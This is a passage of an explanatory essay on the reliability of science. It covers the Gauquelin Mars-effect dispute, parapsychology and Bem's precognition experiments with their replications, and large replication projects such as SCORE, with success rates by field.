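In 1990 the French committee showed Gauquelin its birth data, without the Mars positions, and asked for comments. Nienhuys, a Dutch mathematician who checked the committee's work, later compared those comments with Gauquelin's own files. The committee's data and Gauquelin's files had different birth dates or times for 132 champions. Gauquelin had reported all 20 discrepancies where his version would move a champion into a key sector, none of the 17 where it would move one out, and 19 of the 95 that made no difference to the count.

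If Gauquelin had picked 20 of those 37 decisive cases at random, he would have got this split about once in 16 billion attempts. He must have worked out the Mars positions before deciding what to mention. He did something similar with champions whose births the committee could not trace. He offered data for 37 of the 39 in his files who were born in key sectors, but for 42 of the 134 who were not.

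This happened in 1990, so it does not prove that Gauquelin had selected his earlier data in the same way. The best evidence that he had comes from Ertel, his main defender, who visited him in 1986 and found 1,503 unpublished champions in his files. Of these, 14.8% were born with Mars in a key sector, compared with 21.7% of the 2,888 he had published. Ertel concluded that Gauquelin had been more willing to call a borderline athlete eminent when Mars was in a key sector.

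Nienhuys suspects Gauquelin of a second kind of selection, throwing out doubtful records more readily when they counted against the Mars effect. Sports dictionaries often give the wrong month of birth, or just "Paris" without the district, so a researcher may reasonably wonder whether a town hall has sent the record of someone else with the same name. Gauquelin published 165 champions with such doubtful entries, 31% of them born in key sectors. The French committee found 47 others whom Gauquelin had probably looked for but who were missing from his files, and only three of them (6%) were born in key sectors. This evidence is weaker than that of the corrections, because Nienhuys chose the categories after seeing the data and had to infer which people Gauquelin had searched for.

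### Ertel's defence

In a reply to the American test, printed alongside Rawlins's report, the Gauquelins said that the effect occurs only in the greatest champions and that Kurtz's group had included too many lesser ones. Gauquelin had been making this point since 1960, so it was not simply an excuse for the American failure. They picked out 88 star athletes from the American sample, of whom 19, or 21.6%, were born in key sectors. But they compared that figure with the rate in the American sample as a whole, which was unusually low. 19 out of 88 is only about one standard error above the ordinary base rate of 17%.

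Ertel counted how many reference books mentioned each athlete, so that his measure of fame did not depend on anyone's judgement. He also used slightly wider key sectors, which have a base rate of 22.2%. Among the American champions, the rate rose from 18.1% for those in none of his books to 21.5% for those in one and 25.9% for those in two or more (p = 0.06). The last group contains only 85 people, and its rate is less than one standard error above the base rate. Much of the trend comes from the obscure champions, whose rate is below the base rate for no reason found in the theory.

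Ertel's cleverest argument is that if Gauquelin had let in lesser athletes because of their Mars positions, he would have raised the rate of those positions among the less famous and so hidden any link between Mars and fame. When Ertel put the unpublished athletes back, the link became stronger. This is a good reply to the charge that Gauquelin selected by fame, but it does not rule out that he discarded records that didn't fit the effect. Nienhuys points out that an athlete who appears in several dictionaries is more likely to have conflicting entries, which would have given Gauquelin more excuses to do so.

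The trend also depends on which books one counts. In *On Dr. Nienhuys' stamping the evidence for a Mars effect* (1996), Ertel reports that the rate among the French committee's champions rises from 23% for the least cited to 29% for the most cited. Kurtz, Nienhuys and Sandhu used a slightly different set of books and the narrower sectors, and found no steady rise. Ertel objects that they counted a dictionary from which the committee had taken its names. In a later reply, *Ertel's 'Mars Effect'*, Nienhuys found that the six points on one of Ertel's graphs lay suspiciously close to a straight line. Even if the trend were real, random variation would leave the points that close to a line only about once in 200 times.

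Ertel also accused the French committee of bias. He said its members had looked at champions' Mars positions in Gauquelin's earlier work before making their selection, and had not shown Gauquelin the list before requesting birth data. They had left out Basque pelota players and champions born overseas, two groups with high key-sector rates in Gauquelin's files. Nienhuys admits that the committee failed to consult Gauquelin in time and made many clerical mistakes. But he also checked the French champions in Gauquelin's files whom the committee had left out and who appeared in at least two other sports dictionaries. Only three of these 41 were born in key sectors, so the committee had not lowered the rate by dropping famous athletes.

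### The sceptics' own conduct

The American sceptics handled the Zelen test badly. In their 1977 comments, Zelen, Kurtz and Abell did not discuss the 17% rate found among ordinary people. Instead, they divided the 303 champions by region, into groups too small to show the effect, and argued that it appeared only in Paris. They had some reason to be suspicious of the sample. Zelen had asked for a random one, but Gauquelin had included all 42 of his Parisians, and 13 of them were born in key sectors when about seven would be expected. Without the Parisians, though, the rate was still 20% (53 of 261), which is compatible with either 17% or 22%.

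Rawlins called the outcome of the Zelen test "a clear success for Gauquelin" and said the organisers should have reported it openly. *Skeptics and the "Mars Effect"* (Lippard 1997), a chronology by another sceptic, lists a letter from April 1977 in which, by Rawlins's account, Abell admitted to Kurtz that the test had gone against them. Their article came out about seven months later. The statistician Elizabeth Scott had warned them before publication that their discussion might be misleading, and she offered afterwards to write a correction.

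All three organisers belonged to the Committee for the Scientific Investigation of Claims of the Paranormal, an American sceptics' organisation that Kurtz chaired. Rawlins sat on its council until December 1979, when the other members did not re-elect him. In 1981 he publicly accused the committee of a cover-up and of expelling him for dissent. Its leaders gave other reasons, including a letter he had sent to the University of Toronto on committee notepaper to complain about an astrology conference. Kurtz listed the test among the committee's projects in 1978, but Abell later called it a "personal experiment".

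Philip Klass, another council member, answered Rawlins in *CRYBABY*, but the magazine that had published the accusations refused to print it. Lippard thinks Klass failed to deal with the main complaints. Abell and Kurtz conceded in print in the winter of 1981–82 that 17% was the right base rate. Abell then wrote a fuller reappraisal, which appeared in 1983. He was probably responding to criticism from Kammann (1982), a psychologist and former fellow of the committee, and to the letters that followed. Rawlins was largely right about the Zelen test, but his complaint does not support the Mars effect. He calculated the American result himself and considered it strong evidence against Gauquelin.

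### What nobody can now check

Selection by fame does not fully explain Gauquelin's data. Of his 4,391 published and unpublished champions, about 19.4% were born with Mars in key sectors, which is nearly three standard errors above even the higher base rate of 17.7%. Ertel considered this surplus a real effect. Nienhuys attributes it to discarded records, a lucky first batch and perhaps errors in calculation. Gauquelin died in 1991 and his archive is gone, so nobody can search it for the missing records. In 1997 Nienhuys wrote that the bias need not have been deliberate, but he now calls Gauquelin's one-sided corrections attempted fraud.

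The independent tests are still good reason to reject the effect. Gauquelin handled the data for his own sample of champions, the Belgian sample and the European sample of 1979, so all three could share an error, however many people they included. When other researchers collected the birth data and left out the champions whose births had suggested the idea, the surplus disappeared.

In 1992 Ertel proposed that he and the sceptics test the effect together, using champions from South America and Asia, where the Gauquelins had collected none. New champions would remove the overlap with the old data, but both sides would also have to fix the list of names and the analysis before anyone knew the Mars positions. Nienhuys recommends that two teams do all the work separately to catch mistakes. The French sceptics needed stricter rules as much as Gauquelin did. They had planned for a 2.5% risk of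 confirming a nonexistent effect, but Nienhuys calculates that letting the 1955 champions back in raised it to 9%.

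## What parapsychology shows about false positives in science

Parapsychologists study psychic effects, or "psi", such as telepathy and precognition (sensing future events). Like Gauquelin, they have tested their claims on large samples with ordinary statistics, but for nearly a century and in many laboratories. A review of 309 precognition experiments from 1935 to 1977, in which 62 investigators tested more than 50,000 people, found that participants guessed slightly better than chance. In *Feeling the Future*, Bem (2011) cites this review but acknowledges that most academic psychologists doubt that psi exists. If they are right, something other than psi produced these results, and it may be producing false positives in other sciences too.

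### A control group for science

In a drug trial, the number of patients who recover on a placebo shows how many would have recovered without the drug. In 2009 Allan Crossman suggested that parapsychologists could serve as this kind of control group for science. Scott Alexander explains the idea in his blog post *The Control Group Is Out Of Control* (Slate Star Codex, 2014). To learn how often researchers find effects that aren't there, we would need a community of scientists who had spent decades studying something that doesn't exist. Such a community would be hard to set up deliberately, but Crossman thought parapsychologists had formed one by accident. The argument has three premises.

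1. Psychic effects do not exist, so every positive result in parapsychology is false.
2. Parapsychologists run experiments and use statistics much as other scientists do.
3. They keep getting positive results.

The conclusion is that the usual methods of science often give positive results when there is nothing to find.

Even if this is right, we cannot infer from it what share of published findings are false. Parapsychology could at most reveal the false positive rate, and Ioannidis's formula also requires the power of the studies and the proportion of tested hypotheses that are true. Suppose a field's research habits produce positive results in 30% of tests of false hypotheses, and its studies have 50% power. If one in ten of the tested hypotheses is true, only about 16% of the positive findings are right. If half are true, about 62% are.

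Critics of the argument asked how anyone had established the first premise. If scientists established it by experiment, they used methods that are unreliable according to the argument. If they found psi absurd, they were reasoning like the people who rejected Newton's theory of gravity because it implied that the sun pulls on the earth across empty space.

Physics offers a better reason. *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, 2025) points out that psi would need an explanation beyond the known laws of nature. Some parapsychologists have hoped to find one in quantum entanglement, which links the results of measurements on distant particles. But under quantum theory, no one can use these links to send a message to a distant place or from the future to the present. Like the theory that counted against cold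 fusion, quantum theory has independent support, so sceptics can fairly use it to argue that psi is very improbable, though not that it is impossible.

Another version of the argument does not need the first premise. *Feeling the future* (Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues, 2016) quotes two commentators, LeBel and Peters, who thought Bem's results meant psychologists had to revise either their beliefs about time and causality or their beliefs about the soundness of their own research practices.

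The second premise is doubtful too. Parapsychologists may be more careless than other scientists, or more willing to believe what they hope to find. They also have more to lose from a null result, because if all their experiments fail they may have no subject left, whereas a biologist whose hypothesis fails still has living things to study. But parapsychologists adopted some safeguards early. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the 1970s the *European Journal of Parapsychology* was using a prototype of the registered report, a format in which a journal agrees to publish a study before anyone knows the results.

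Alexander told a reader that he doubted parapsychologists were generally as good as other researchers, and that he meant "control group" more as a metaphor. He thinks other scientists can learn what they need to improve from the mistakes of the best parapsychologists. His claim is more modest than Crossman's and easier to defend.

### Bem's nine experiments

In 2011, Daryl Bem, a psychologist at Cornell University, reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. He reversed the order of events in tests of well-known psychological effects, so that people responded before the supposed cause occurred. A leading journal of social psychology published the paper.

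In the first experiment, each of 100 students saw two curtains on a computer screen and clicked on the one they guessed had a picture behind it. The computer randomly chose the picture and the side only after the click. If the student had picked that side, the curtain opened to show the picture, and otherwise it showed a blank wall. Each student did this 36 times, and between a third and a half of the pictures were erotic. Bem predicted that people would sense where an erotic picture was going to be.

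The students chose the right side in 53.1% of the trials with erotic pictures (p = 0.01) and 49.8% of the others. In the erotic trials, they guessed correctly 828 times out of 1,560, when chance would give 780. The difference is about one extra correct guess for every two students. Bem measured the effect size as the average distance from chance in standard deviations. It was 0.25 in this experiment and averaged 0.22 across all nine, eight of which gave significant results.

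By a rough calculation, an experiment with 100 participants and an effect size of 0.22 would succeed about 70% of the time, and at least eight out of nine such experiments would succeed about 20% of the time. So some critics' objection that Bem's eight successes out of nine were too good to be true looks weak. A more worrying sign is that his smaller experiments tended to find larger effects, which can happen when a researcher keeps testing people only until the result becomes significant.

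### Three failures and ninety experiments

Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012) repeated Bem's ninth experiment in *Failing the Future*. It had the largest effect (0.42), and Bem had said it would be among the easiest to replicate. Participants saw 48 words and then typed all they could remember. Next, a computer chose 24 of the words at random, and participants practised them. In Bem's experiment, people had remembered more of the words they would later practise than of the others.

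The three psychologists preregistered their plans and each tested 50 people at a different British university, using Bem's own software. In Bem's study, the experimenter who decided what misspelled words were meant to be could see which words were practice words. Bem said this had made very little difference, but the new studies corrected the flaw by giving these decisions to people who did not know which were the practice words.

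Participants remembered slightly fewer of the practice words than of the others (p = 0.83). Several journals rejected the report before *PLOS ONE* published it. Rejections like these can add to publication bias.

Together the three studies had a 99.9% chance of detecting an effect as large as Bem's. They had a much lower chance of detecting the smaller effect that Bem and his supporters later claimed.

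That claim came from a meta-analysis in which Bem and colleagues pooled 90 experiments from 33 laboratories in 14 countries, with 12,406 participants. The average effect was 0.09, which in the curtain experiment would mean guessing right about 51% of the time. They calculated a Bayes factor of about five billion in favour of psi, meaning the results were that many times more likely under their psi hypothesis than under chance. Without Bem's own experiments and those that were not designed as replications, the average effect was 0.06 and the Bayes factor was still 3,853.

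They also looked for signs that unsuccessful studies were missing. By one calculation, reducing the average to a trivial 0.01 would take 544 unknown studies with almost no effect. Most of their other tests also suggested little bias. But one test, which corrects for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, reduced the average to 0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.05.

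### Signals and shared flaws

Alexander's essay, a response to a 2014 version of this meta-analysis, lists ten common proposals for making science more reliable, such as larger samples, replication, stricter thresholds for significance and a search for unpublished studies. By his count, Bem's team met all but two, preregistration and large effects. Alexander still thought the conclusion was false. He accepted that the team had picked up a signal, but suspected that it came from poor experimental technique. Repetition, larger samples and meta-analyses do not remove such a flaw.

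The Bayes factor compares psi only with chance, so it can rule out luck but not a flaw that the studies share. For someone who puts the probability that psi is real at one in a million, a shared flaw is still a far better explanation, and adding more studies of the same kind would not change that.

Alexander also found only seven studies on the list that were both peer-reviewed and described as exact replications. Three had clearly positive effects, two were near zero and two were clearly negative, and the average effect was about 0.03. The list includes a replication from 2004, seven years before Bem's paper came out. Alexander mocked its inclusion, but the date alone is not a good objection, because Bem had been offering his materials to other researchers since 2000.

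His favourite example of a flaw that nobody could find comes from Richard Wiseman and Marilyn Schlitz, two parapsychologists who studied whether people can sense being stared at. A volunteer sat alone in a room while an experimenter in another room watched by video at random times, and a sensor on the volunteer's skin measured signs of anxiety. Schlitz, who believed in psi, kept finding that people reacted to the stares, while Wiseman, a sceptic, kept finding that they did not.

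Wiseman and Schlitz decided to run the experiment together. According to Slate Star Codex, they agreed on every detail, used the same laboratory and equipment, and randomly divided the sessions between them. Each greeted the volunteers, gave the instructions and did the staring in their own sessions. Schlitz's sessions again gave evidence of psi, and Wiseman's gave none. When discussing the results, each raised the possibility that the other had tampered with the computer.

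An experimenter's expectations can affect a study's results. Robert Rosenthal told one laboratory that its rats came from an intelligent breed and another that its rats came from a dull one. The rats were the same, but the first laboratory reported much better learning. The staring experiment is harder to explain this way, because even a volunteer who wanted to please Schlitz could not know when to react. Alexander guesses that its results came from a mixture of unconscious cues, statistical errors, fraud and undiscovered causes.

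The difference in results may also be due to chance, since a significant result and a nonsignificant one do not necessarily differ significantly from each other. Having a believer like Schlitz run the experiment is evidently not enough to produce a positive result. In a later joint study, published in 2006, neither Schlitz nor Wiseman found an effect. Schlitz and Delorme (2021), *Examining implicit beliefs in a replication attempt of a time-reversed priming task*, describes Schlitz's attempt to replicate another of Bem's experiments. FORRT's *Feeling the future*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists that attempt as a failure, although one of its secondary predictions came true.

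### A test that both sides designed

A null result from sceptics rarely satisfies believers. When Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues ran a preregistered replication of the curtain experiment and found no effect, Bem objected that their erotic pictures were unsuitable. Kekecs and colleagues therefore settled such questions in advance for their Transparent Psi Project. They invited 29 experts, including Bem, to revise the plan until they agreed it was sound. Fifteen of the experts thought Bem had found psi and 14 did not. The panel also approved a written conclusion for each possible outcome before the experiment began.

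The organisers also tried to make it hard for anyone to depart from the rules during the experiment. All ten laboratories, in nine countries, used the same program on a central server. The program sent every guess to a public archive, where people could watch the data arrive, and the archive recorded any later change. Experimenters had to send in a video of a practice session to show that they could follow the instructions. Outside auditors checked the software, the data and the training, and found only minor problems, such as a server log that kept overwriting itself.

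The 2,115 participants chose the right side in 49.89% of 37,836 trials with erotic pictures. That is about 40 fewer correct guesses than expected by chance, whereas Bem's success rate would have produced about 1,160 more than chance. The organisers estimated that the true rate was between 49.1% and 50.7%. They calculated that the result was 72 times more likely if people were guessing than if they could do better than chance. By that ratio, someone who was 99% sure of the effect beforehand should now be 58% sure.

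The design had at least a 95% chance of detecting a true success rate of 51%, but would probably have missed one of 50.2%. The meta-analysis had estimated a success rate of roughly 51.6% for this experiment, its most successful, well above the range consistent with the new data. The new study had more than twice as many participants as the 14 earlier studies combined.

Some parapsychologists think that believers ("sheep") score above chance and sceptics ("goats") below it, so the two groups cancel out. If so, people who did well on the odd-numbered trials should also have done well on the even-numbered ones, but the correlation was only 0.03. The experimenter's belief didn't seem to matter either. Most of the laboratories had sceptical leaders, but Patrizio Tressoldi, a co-author of Bem's meta-analysis, ran one in Padua that tested 291 people. A believing experimenter could still have an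 advantage of perhaps two percentage points within the margin of error, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the overall result.

Replication Index's *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (2018) had already called on the journal to withdraw Bem's paper. A note added in 2023 says that the new result indirectly confirms that Bem used questionable practices. The failed replication does make such practices more likely, but it cannot show what went wrong in the original study, and Bem may have gotten his results by chance.

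Few people outside psychology heard about the new result. The Skeptic's *The Transparent Psi Project* contrasts its lack of headlines with the attention Bem received, including an appearance on *The Colbert Report*. Bayesian Spectacles' *The Psi of Eros* asks whether the same procedure could test homeopathy or faith healing. The procedure would also suit astrology. Astrologers and sceptics could agree in advance on the volunteers, the questions and the score that would count as success, then test the professionals who did slightly better than chance in 2024.

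### An effect that replicated once

Walleczek and colleagues ran the curtain experiment again online, in three preregistered studies with 26,483 participants. They also ran it without participants, using a second random number generator to make the guesses. These runs tested whether the procedure itself favoured one outcome, and their results were consistent with chance.

| Test of the curtain experiment | Trials with erotic pictures | Correct | Standard errors from 50% |
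|---|---|---|---|
| Bem | 1,560 | 53.1% | 2.4 above |
| Kekecs and colleagues | 37,836 | 49.89% | 0.4 below |
| Walleczek and colleagues, first study | 37,836 | 49.48% | 2.0 below |
| Walleczek and colleagues, second study | 127,000 | 49.65% | 2.5 below |
| Walleczek and colleagues, third study | 217,800 | 50.07% | 0.7 above |

The first study found no sign of the effect Bem had reported. But its participants did slightly worse than chance, and the researchers noticed that this would be significant (p = 0.042) if they counted deviations in either direction. They thought people might be using precognition to avoid the erotic pictures. Because the data had suggested this idea, they preregistered it and tested it in a second study, more than three times as large. The result was again significantly below chance (p = 0.013).

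Most scientists would regard this as a successful replication, and in many fields the researchers would have stopped there and published it. Instead they ran a third, larger study, and the effect disappeared. Each of the last two studies had about a 95% chance of detecting the effect if it was real. The success of the second therefore multiplied the odds in favour of a real effect by about 38, and the failure of the third divided them by about 20. Together, the two results only about double the odds, which is far too little to support such an improbable claim. Pooling all 420,472 trials, including some from a variant of the first study that the table leaves out, gives a success rate of 49.89%. Chance would produce a deviation from 50% at least that large about 16% of the time.

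Walleczek and colleagues think a false positive is the more plausible explanation, but they have not identified a cause and call the result an "unidentified laboratory phenomenon". They say almost all other recent preregistered replications in parapsychology have found no effect.

Some psi researchers see failed replications as a feature of psi. They suggest that psi fades when people try to confirm it, that it sometimes reverses direction, or that a sceptical experimenter's own psi suppresses it. Rabeyron (2020), in *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False*, places Bem's work in a long tradition of research that raises difficult questions about reality and consciousness.

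If elusive psi predicts the same failures as no psi, the failures have a likelihood ratio of 1 and cannot support either view. The defence also fits badly with the meta-analysis, which argued that independent researchers could replicate Bem's results. A few parapsychologists have tried to make the idea testable by looking for patterns that ordinary failures would not produce. *Nailing jelly* reports two such experiments by a team that included an early proponent of this approach, and neither found such a pattern.

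### Which replications gave the right answer

If precognition played no part in Bem's results, as the large studies suggest, most of the earlier replications misleadingly favored it. Independence did not prevent this, since the 69 replications by independent investigators still had a positive average effect. Direct replications had an average effect of 0.08, no closer to zero than the 0.05 average for those that changed the method. Peer-reviewed studies and studies that had not been peer reviewed both averaged 0.06. One statistical correction for small studies brought the average close to zero, but others did not, and in 2016 nobody could be sure which to trust.

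The tests that gave the right answer were large, with an analysis fixed in advance and data that nobody could leave out unnoticed. The Transparent Psi Project used so many safeguards together that its results cannot show which ones mattered. Walleczek's team used no outside auditors, laboratory logs or training videos and still failed to find Bem's effect, so those precautions were probably not essential. The second online study was preregistered and had a large sample, but it still produced a misleading positive result, which only another large study exposed.

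All these tests looked for an effect that probably doesn't exist, but a procedure too insensitive to detect a real effect would also have found nothing. The organisers used computer simulations to show that their statistics could detect a success rate of 51%, and the runs without participants showed that the procedure did not create false effects. Neither check shows that the experiment would have detected a real psychological effect of that size. To show that, researchers would have to apply the same safeguards to an effect that everyone accepts.

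## How often published scientific findings replicate

Since about 2010, researchers have repeated large numbers of published studies to investigate directly what share of a field's findings are wrong. Parapsychology cannot show this share for other fields.

### Three early projects

The drug company Amgen wanted to develop treatments from published cancer research, so its scientists first tried to confirm 53 landmark laboratory studies. Glenn Begley and Lee Ellis reported in *Nature* in 2012 that they could confirm only six, or 11%. When an attempt failed, the scientists contacted the original authors to look for a reason. Amgen had promised some of them confidentiality, so Begley and Ellis did not name the studies, and nobody else can check the figure. Amgen's scientists had also deliberately chosen papers that described something new, and new ideas are probably wrong more often than familiar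 ones.

The Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies that three leading psychology journals had published in 2008. Their paper, *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), reported that 97% of the original studies had statistically significant results but only 36% of the replications did. The average effect size, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

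The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. No paper described its experiments in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat them without asking the authors, and for about a third of the experiments the authors gave no useful help. The team completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. Timothy Errington and colleagues reported in 2021 that 46% of the effects passed more of the project's five tests of success than they failed. The median effect was 85% smaller than the original.

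### The SCORE replications

Each of these projects covered a single field. But SCORE, a project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, covered business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports that SCORE's organisers drew 3,900 papers from 2009 to 2018 at random, keeping the mix of journals and years representative, and made 1,500 of them available for replication. They took one claim from most papers. Every claim was a positive result, usually with a p-value below 0.05.

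Research teams then picked papers whose studies they had the skills and money to repeat, so the final sample was no longer random. Psychology's share of the papers rose from 24% to 35%, probably because many of its experiments are cheap to run. The teams started work on 198 papers and finished 164, from 54 journals, testing 274 claims.

The teams used the original materials where they could get them. Before starting, they sent their plans to independent reviewers and to at least one of the original authors, if any were willing. They then preregistered the plans. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

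With each paper counted equally, 49.3% of the replications found a significant effect in the same pattern as the original (95% confidence interval 43.8% to 54.7%), 40.4% found no significant effect, and 9.7% found a significant effect in an opposing pattern. With each claim counted separately, the success rate was 55.1%. A few replications had low power, but the average was about 93%, so about that share should have succeeded if all the original estimates had been accurate.

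The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes along with variation in the other, so the typical share fell from about 6% to 1%.

This shrinkage also means that the 99.6% figure probably overstates the replications' power, because it assumes that the original effect size was right. The median replication had 545 participants. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study of that size has only about a 65% chance of finding a significant result. Some of the replications with null results therefore probably missed a small but real effect.

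| Field | Papers | Success rate | Median correlation, original | Median correlation, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 36 | 47.2% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Economics | 24 | 42.5% | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Education | 13 | 63.1% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Political science | 15 | 52.0% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Psychology | 58 | 49.0% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Sociology | 18 | 51.1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |

In SCORE, psychology findings replicated about as often as those in the other fields, though psychology has the worst reputation of them. Chance alone would often produce differences as large as those in the table (p = 0.76), and the high figure for education comes from only 13 papers.

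For 66 of the papers, the second team used existing data that the original researchers had not used, and 51% of these replications succeeded, compared with 48% for the 98 papers whose replications used newly collected data. The median correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.11 with newly collected data but only from 0.13 to 0.10 with existing data. The replications with existing data still had no clear advantage in success rate, partly because the original effects were small and some of the replications had low power.

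### Thirteen ways to count a success

Researchers can define a successful replication in many ways. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* lists 50 measures, each suited to a different question. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures to their results and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

Suppose, for example, that a study of 100 students finds a correlation of 0.30 between how long they sleep and their exam marks. A second team then tests 400 students and gets a correlation of 0.08, which is not significant (p = 0.11).

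The measure that gave 74.8% pools the two studies, giving more weight to the larger one, and treats the replication as a success if the combined result is significant in the original direction. Here the combined correlation is 0.12 (p = 0.005), so the replication counts as a success.

Under the measure that gave 28.6%, a replication succeeds only if the original estimate falls inside the replication's 95% confidence interval. Here that interval runs from −0.02 to 0.18, which excludes the original 0.30, so the same replication fails.

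Pooling makes it easier for a finding to count as replicated, because the original study counts towards its own confirmation. If the second team had tested 100 students and found a correlation of exactly zero, the combined result would still have been significant (p = 0.03). Pooling makes sense only if the original result would have been published even if it had not been positive.

The interval measure is strict because it treats the original estimate as exact, which is a problem when the replication is very precise. If the second team had tested 4,000 students and found a correlation of 0.25, its interval would run from 0.22 to 0.28. The replication would count as a failure, even though it would have confirmed beyond reasonable doubt that sleep and marks are correlated.

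Another measure, "small telescopes", tests whether the original study was big enough to have found the effect. A replication fails if it shows that the effect is smaller than one the original study would have had a 33% chance of detecting. About 69% of the papers passed. The replication teams also judged for themselves whether each finding had replicated, and they nearly always went by statistical significance.

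The best measure of replication depends on what someone wants to know. A student who wonders whether sleep matters at all can check whether the replication also found a significant effect in the same direction. A school considering a later start needs to know how much marks would improve, so the size of the effect matters more.

### Repeating only the analysis

SCORE also tested whether other researchers could get the published numbers from the original data, which ought to be much easier than repeating a study. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 papers, but authors shared them for only about a quarter. The share was 54% in political science and only 3% in education.

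The team reanalysed 143 papers. Analysts got exactly the published numbers for 54% of them and at least roughly the same numbers for 74%, meaning effects within 15% of the original and p-values within 0.05. According to the Center for Open Science, these figures rose to 77% and 91% when the authors had shared both data and code. They fell to 11% and 38% when analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as a census. Failures with rebuilt datasets are weaker evidence of a mistake in the paper, because the analysts may have assembled slightly different data.

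In a third SCORE study, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Balazs Aczel and colleagues gave the original data and question from each of 100 studies to at least five analysts, who each chose how to analyse the data. Only 34% of their results were within 0.05 standard deviations of the published effect, and 57% were within 0.2. But 74% of the analyses led to the same conclusion as the original, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. A published confidence interval leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of analysis, because it is calculated from only one.

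More recent papers in leading journals do better on such checks. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, examined 110 articles from journals that require authors to share data and code. They reproduced more than 85% of the published claims. When they changed the analysis in reasonable ways, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction.

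Many of these checks took place at one-day events called replication games, where small teams each worked on a paper they had chosen in advance. In the working version of the paper, Brodeur gives a robustness rate of 78% for analyses in which teams changed the measure of the supposed cause, but only 45% for those in which they changed the measure of the outcome. More experienced teams found more problems. The articles appeared in 12 prestigious journals in 2022 and 2023, so the project may overstate how reproducible the two fields are as a whole.

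The median effect in these reanalyses was 99% as large as the published one, whereas the typical effect in the SCORE replications shrank by more than half. The two results are compatible because a reanalysis uses the same people, so any luck in the original sample remains.

Some of the teams added new data, such as a later round of the same survey, and 87% of the significant estimates held up. That is far above SCORE's rate, but a later round repeats most of the original method, and the teams chose when to add new data.

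### Medicine, biology and the physical sciences

The large medical trials that doctors rely on seem to replicate fairly well. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* looked for later evidence on 89 very highly cited studies of treatments. It found suitable replications for 24, and 20 of those studies held up. Many of the replications were meta-analyses that included the original study, so the researchers recalculated the results without it where they could. The sample covers only treatments that someone thought worth testing again.

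A review of replications published in 2018 and 2019, *Epidemiological characteristics and prevalence rates of research reproducibility across disciplines*, found a similar contrast between fields, with success rates of 86% in the health sciences and 29% in psychology. But the psychology figure includes 37 studies from a single document that did not clearly report their outcomes. Without that document, the rate rises to 51%. The review also included some reanalyses of old data, which succeeded more often than studies with new data.

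Replication rates look lower in laboratory biology. *How to build reproducibility into scientific publishing* (Szabo, 2026) cites failure rates of 80% or more in large replication efforts in preclinical research, the work on cells and animals that precedes trials in people. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative reported in 2025 that 15% to 45% of the 47 biomedical experiments it repeated were successful, depending on the criterion. In *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research*, seven of 25 replications (28%) succeeded.

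Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, examined 400 papers on the immune system of fruit flies. According to EPFL's *Scientists investigate 400 biological cold cases*, irreproducible claims were no more common among inexperienced authors. They came most often from researchers who worked in other fields or had taken up the subject opportunistically, and their share grew as the subject became fashionable.

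Replication rates are harder to find for the physical sciences. In chemistry, Jongwoo Park, Joshua Howe and David Sholl collected published measurements of how much carbon dioxide certain porous crystals absorb (*How Reproducible Are Isotherm Measurements in Metal–Organic Frameworks?*, 2017). Chemists had made thousands of these materials but measured only 15 of them often enough for a firm comparison. About a fifth of the measurements disagreed with the rest. That is a better record than SCORE's, though an outsider might expect more agreement in a field that can measure its samples directly.

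Physicists have recently documented some mistaken discoveries. The University of Minnesota's *Pribiag part of team tackling confirmation bias in condensed matter physics* describes a 2026 paper with four case studies from topological physics. In each, relying too heavily on a single "smoking gun" could lead physicists to misread what they had seen. CNRS's *Sharing data to make science more reliable* explains that patterns that look like a major discovery often come from fine-tuning a complex sample. The physicists recommend sharing more data so that others can see the results that did not fit.

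A team in Copenhagen reported signs of Majoranas, which are particle-like disturbances in a material and could make quantum computers less sensitive to noise. Scientific American reports that no other group has replicated the result. Physicists in Austria studied nanowires like the Copenhagen team's and saw similar electrical signals, but these turned out to have a mundane cause. Charles Marcus, of the Copenhagen team, replies that the Austrian study was not an identical replication, partly because it used a different chemical. He has offered to provide wires to another group.

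Four case studies cannot show how common such errors are. All four come from the frontier of physics, where researchers look for faint signals of things nobody has clearly seen, while most of physics concerns effects that other people have used for decades.

### Selective publication and small samples

Journals publish far more positive results than researchers could plausibly get. The SCORE team extracted every claim from 200 papers and found that 2,747 of the 3,066 claims (90%) were statistically significant. To get that rate honestly, researchers would need high statistical power and would have to be right about nearly everything they tested.

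Registered reports suggest what the rate might be without this selection, because journals accept them before anyone knows the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of ordinary psychology papers but only 44% of registered reports. Psychologists may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

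Brodeur found another sign of selection in economics and political science. Published results cluster just above the threshold for significance, but results from reanalyses of the same data do not. Journals could cause this by rejecting results that narrowly miss the threshold, and researchers could by adjusting an analysis until its result passes.

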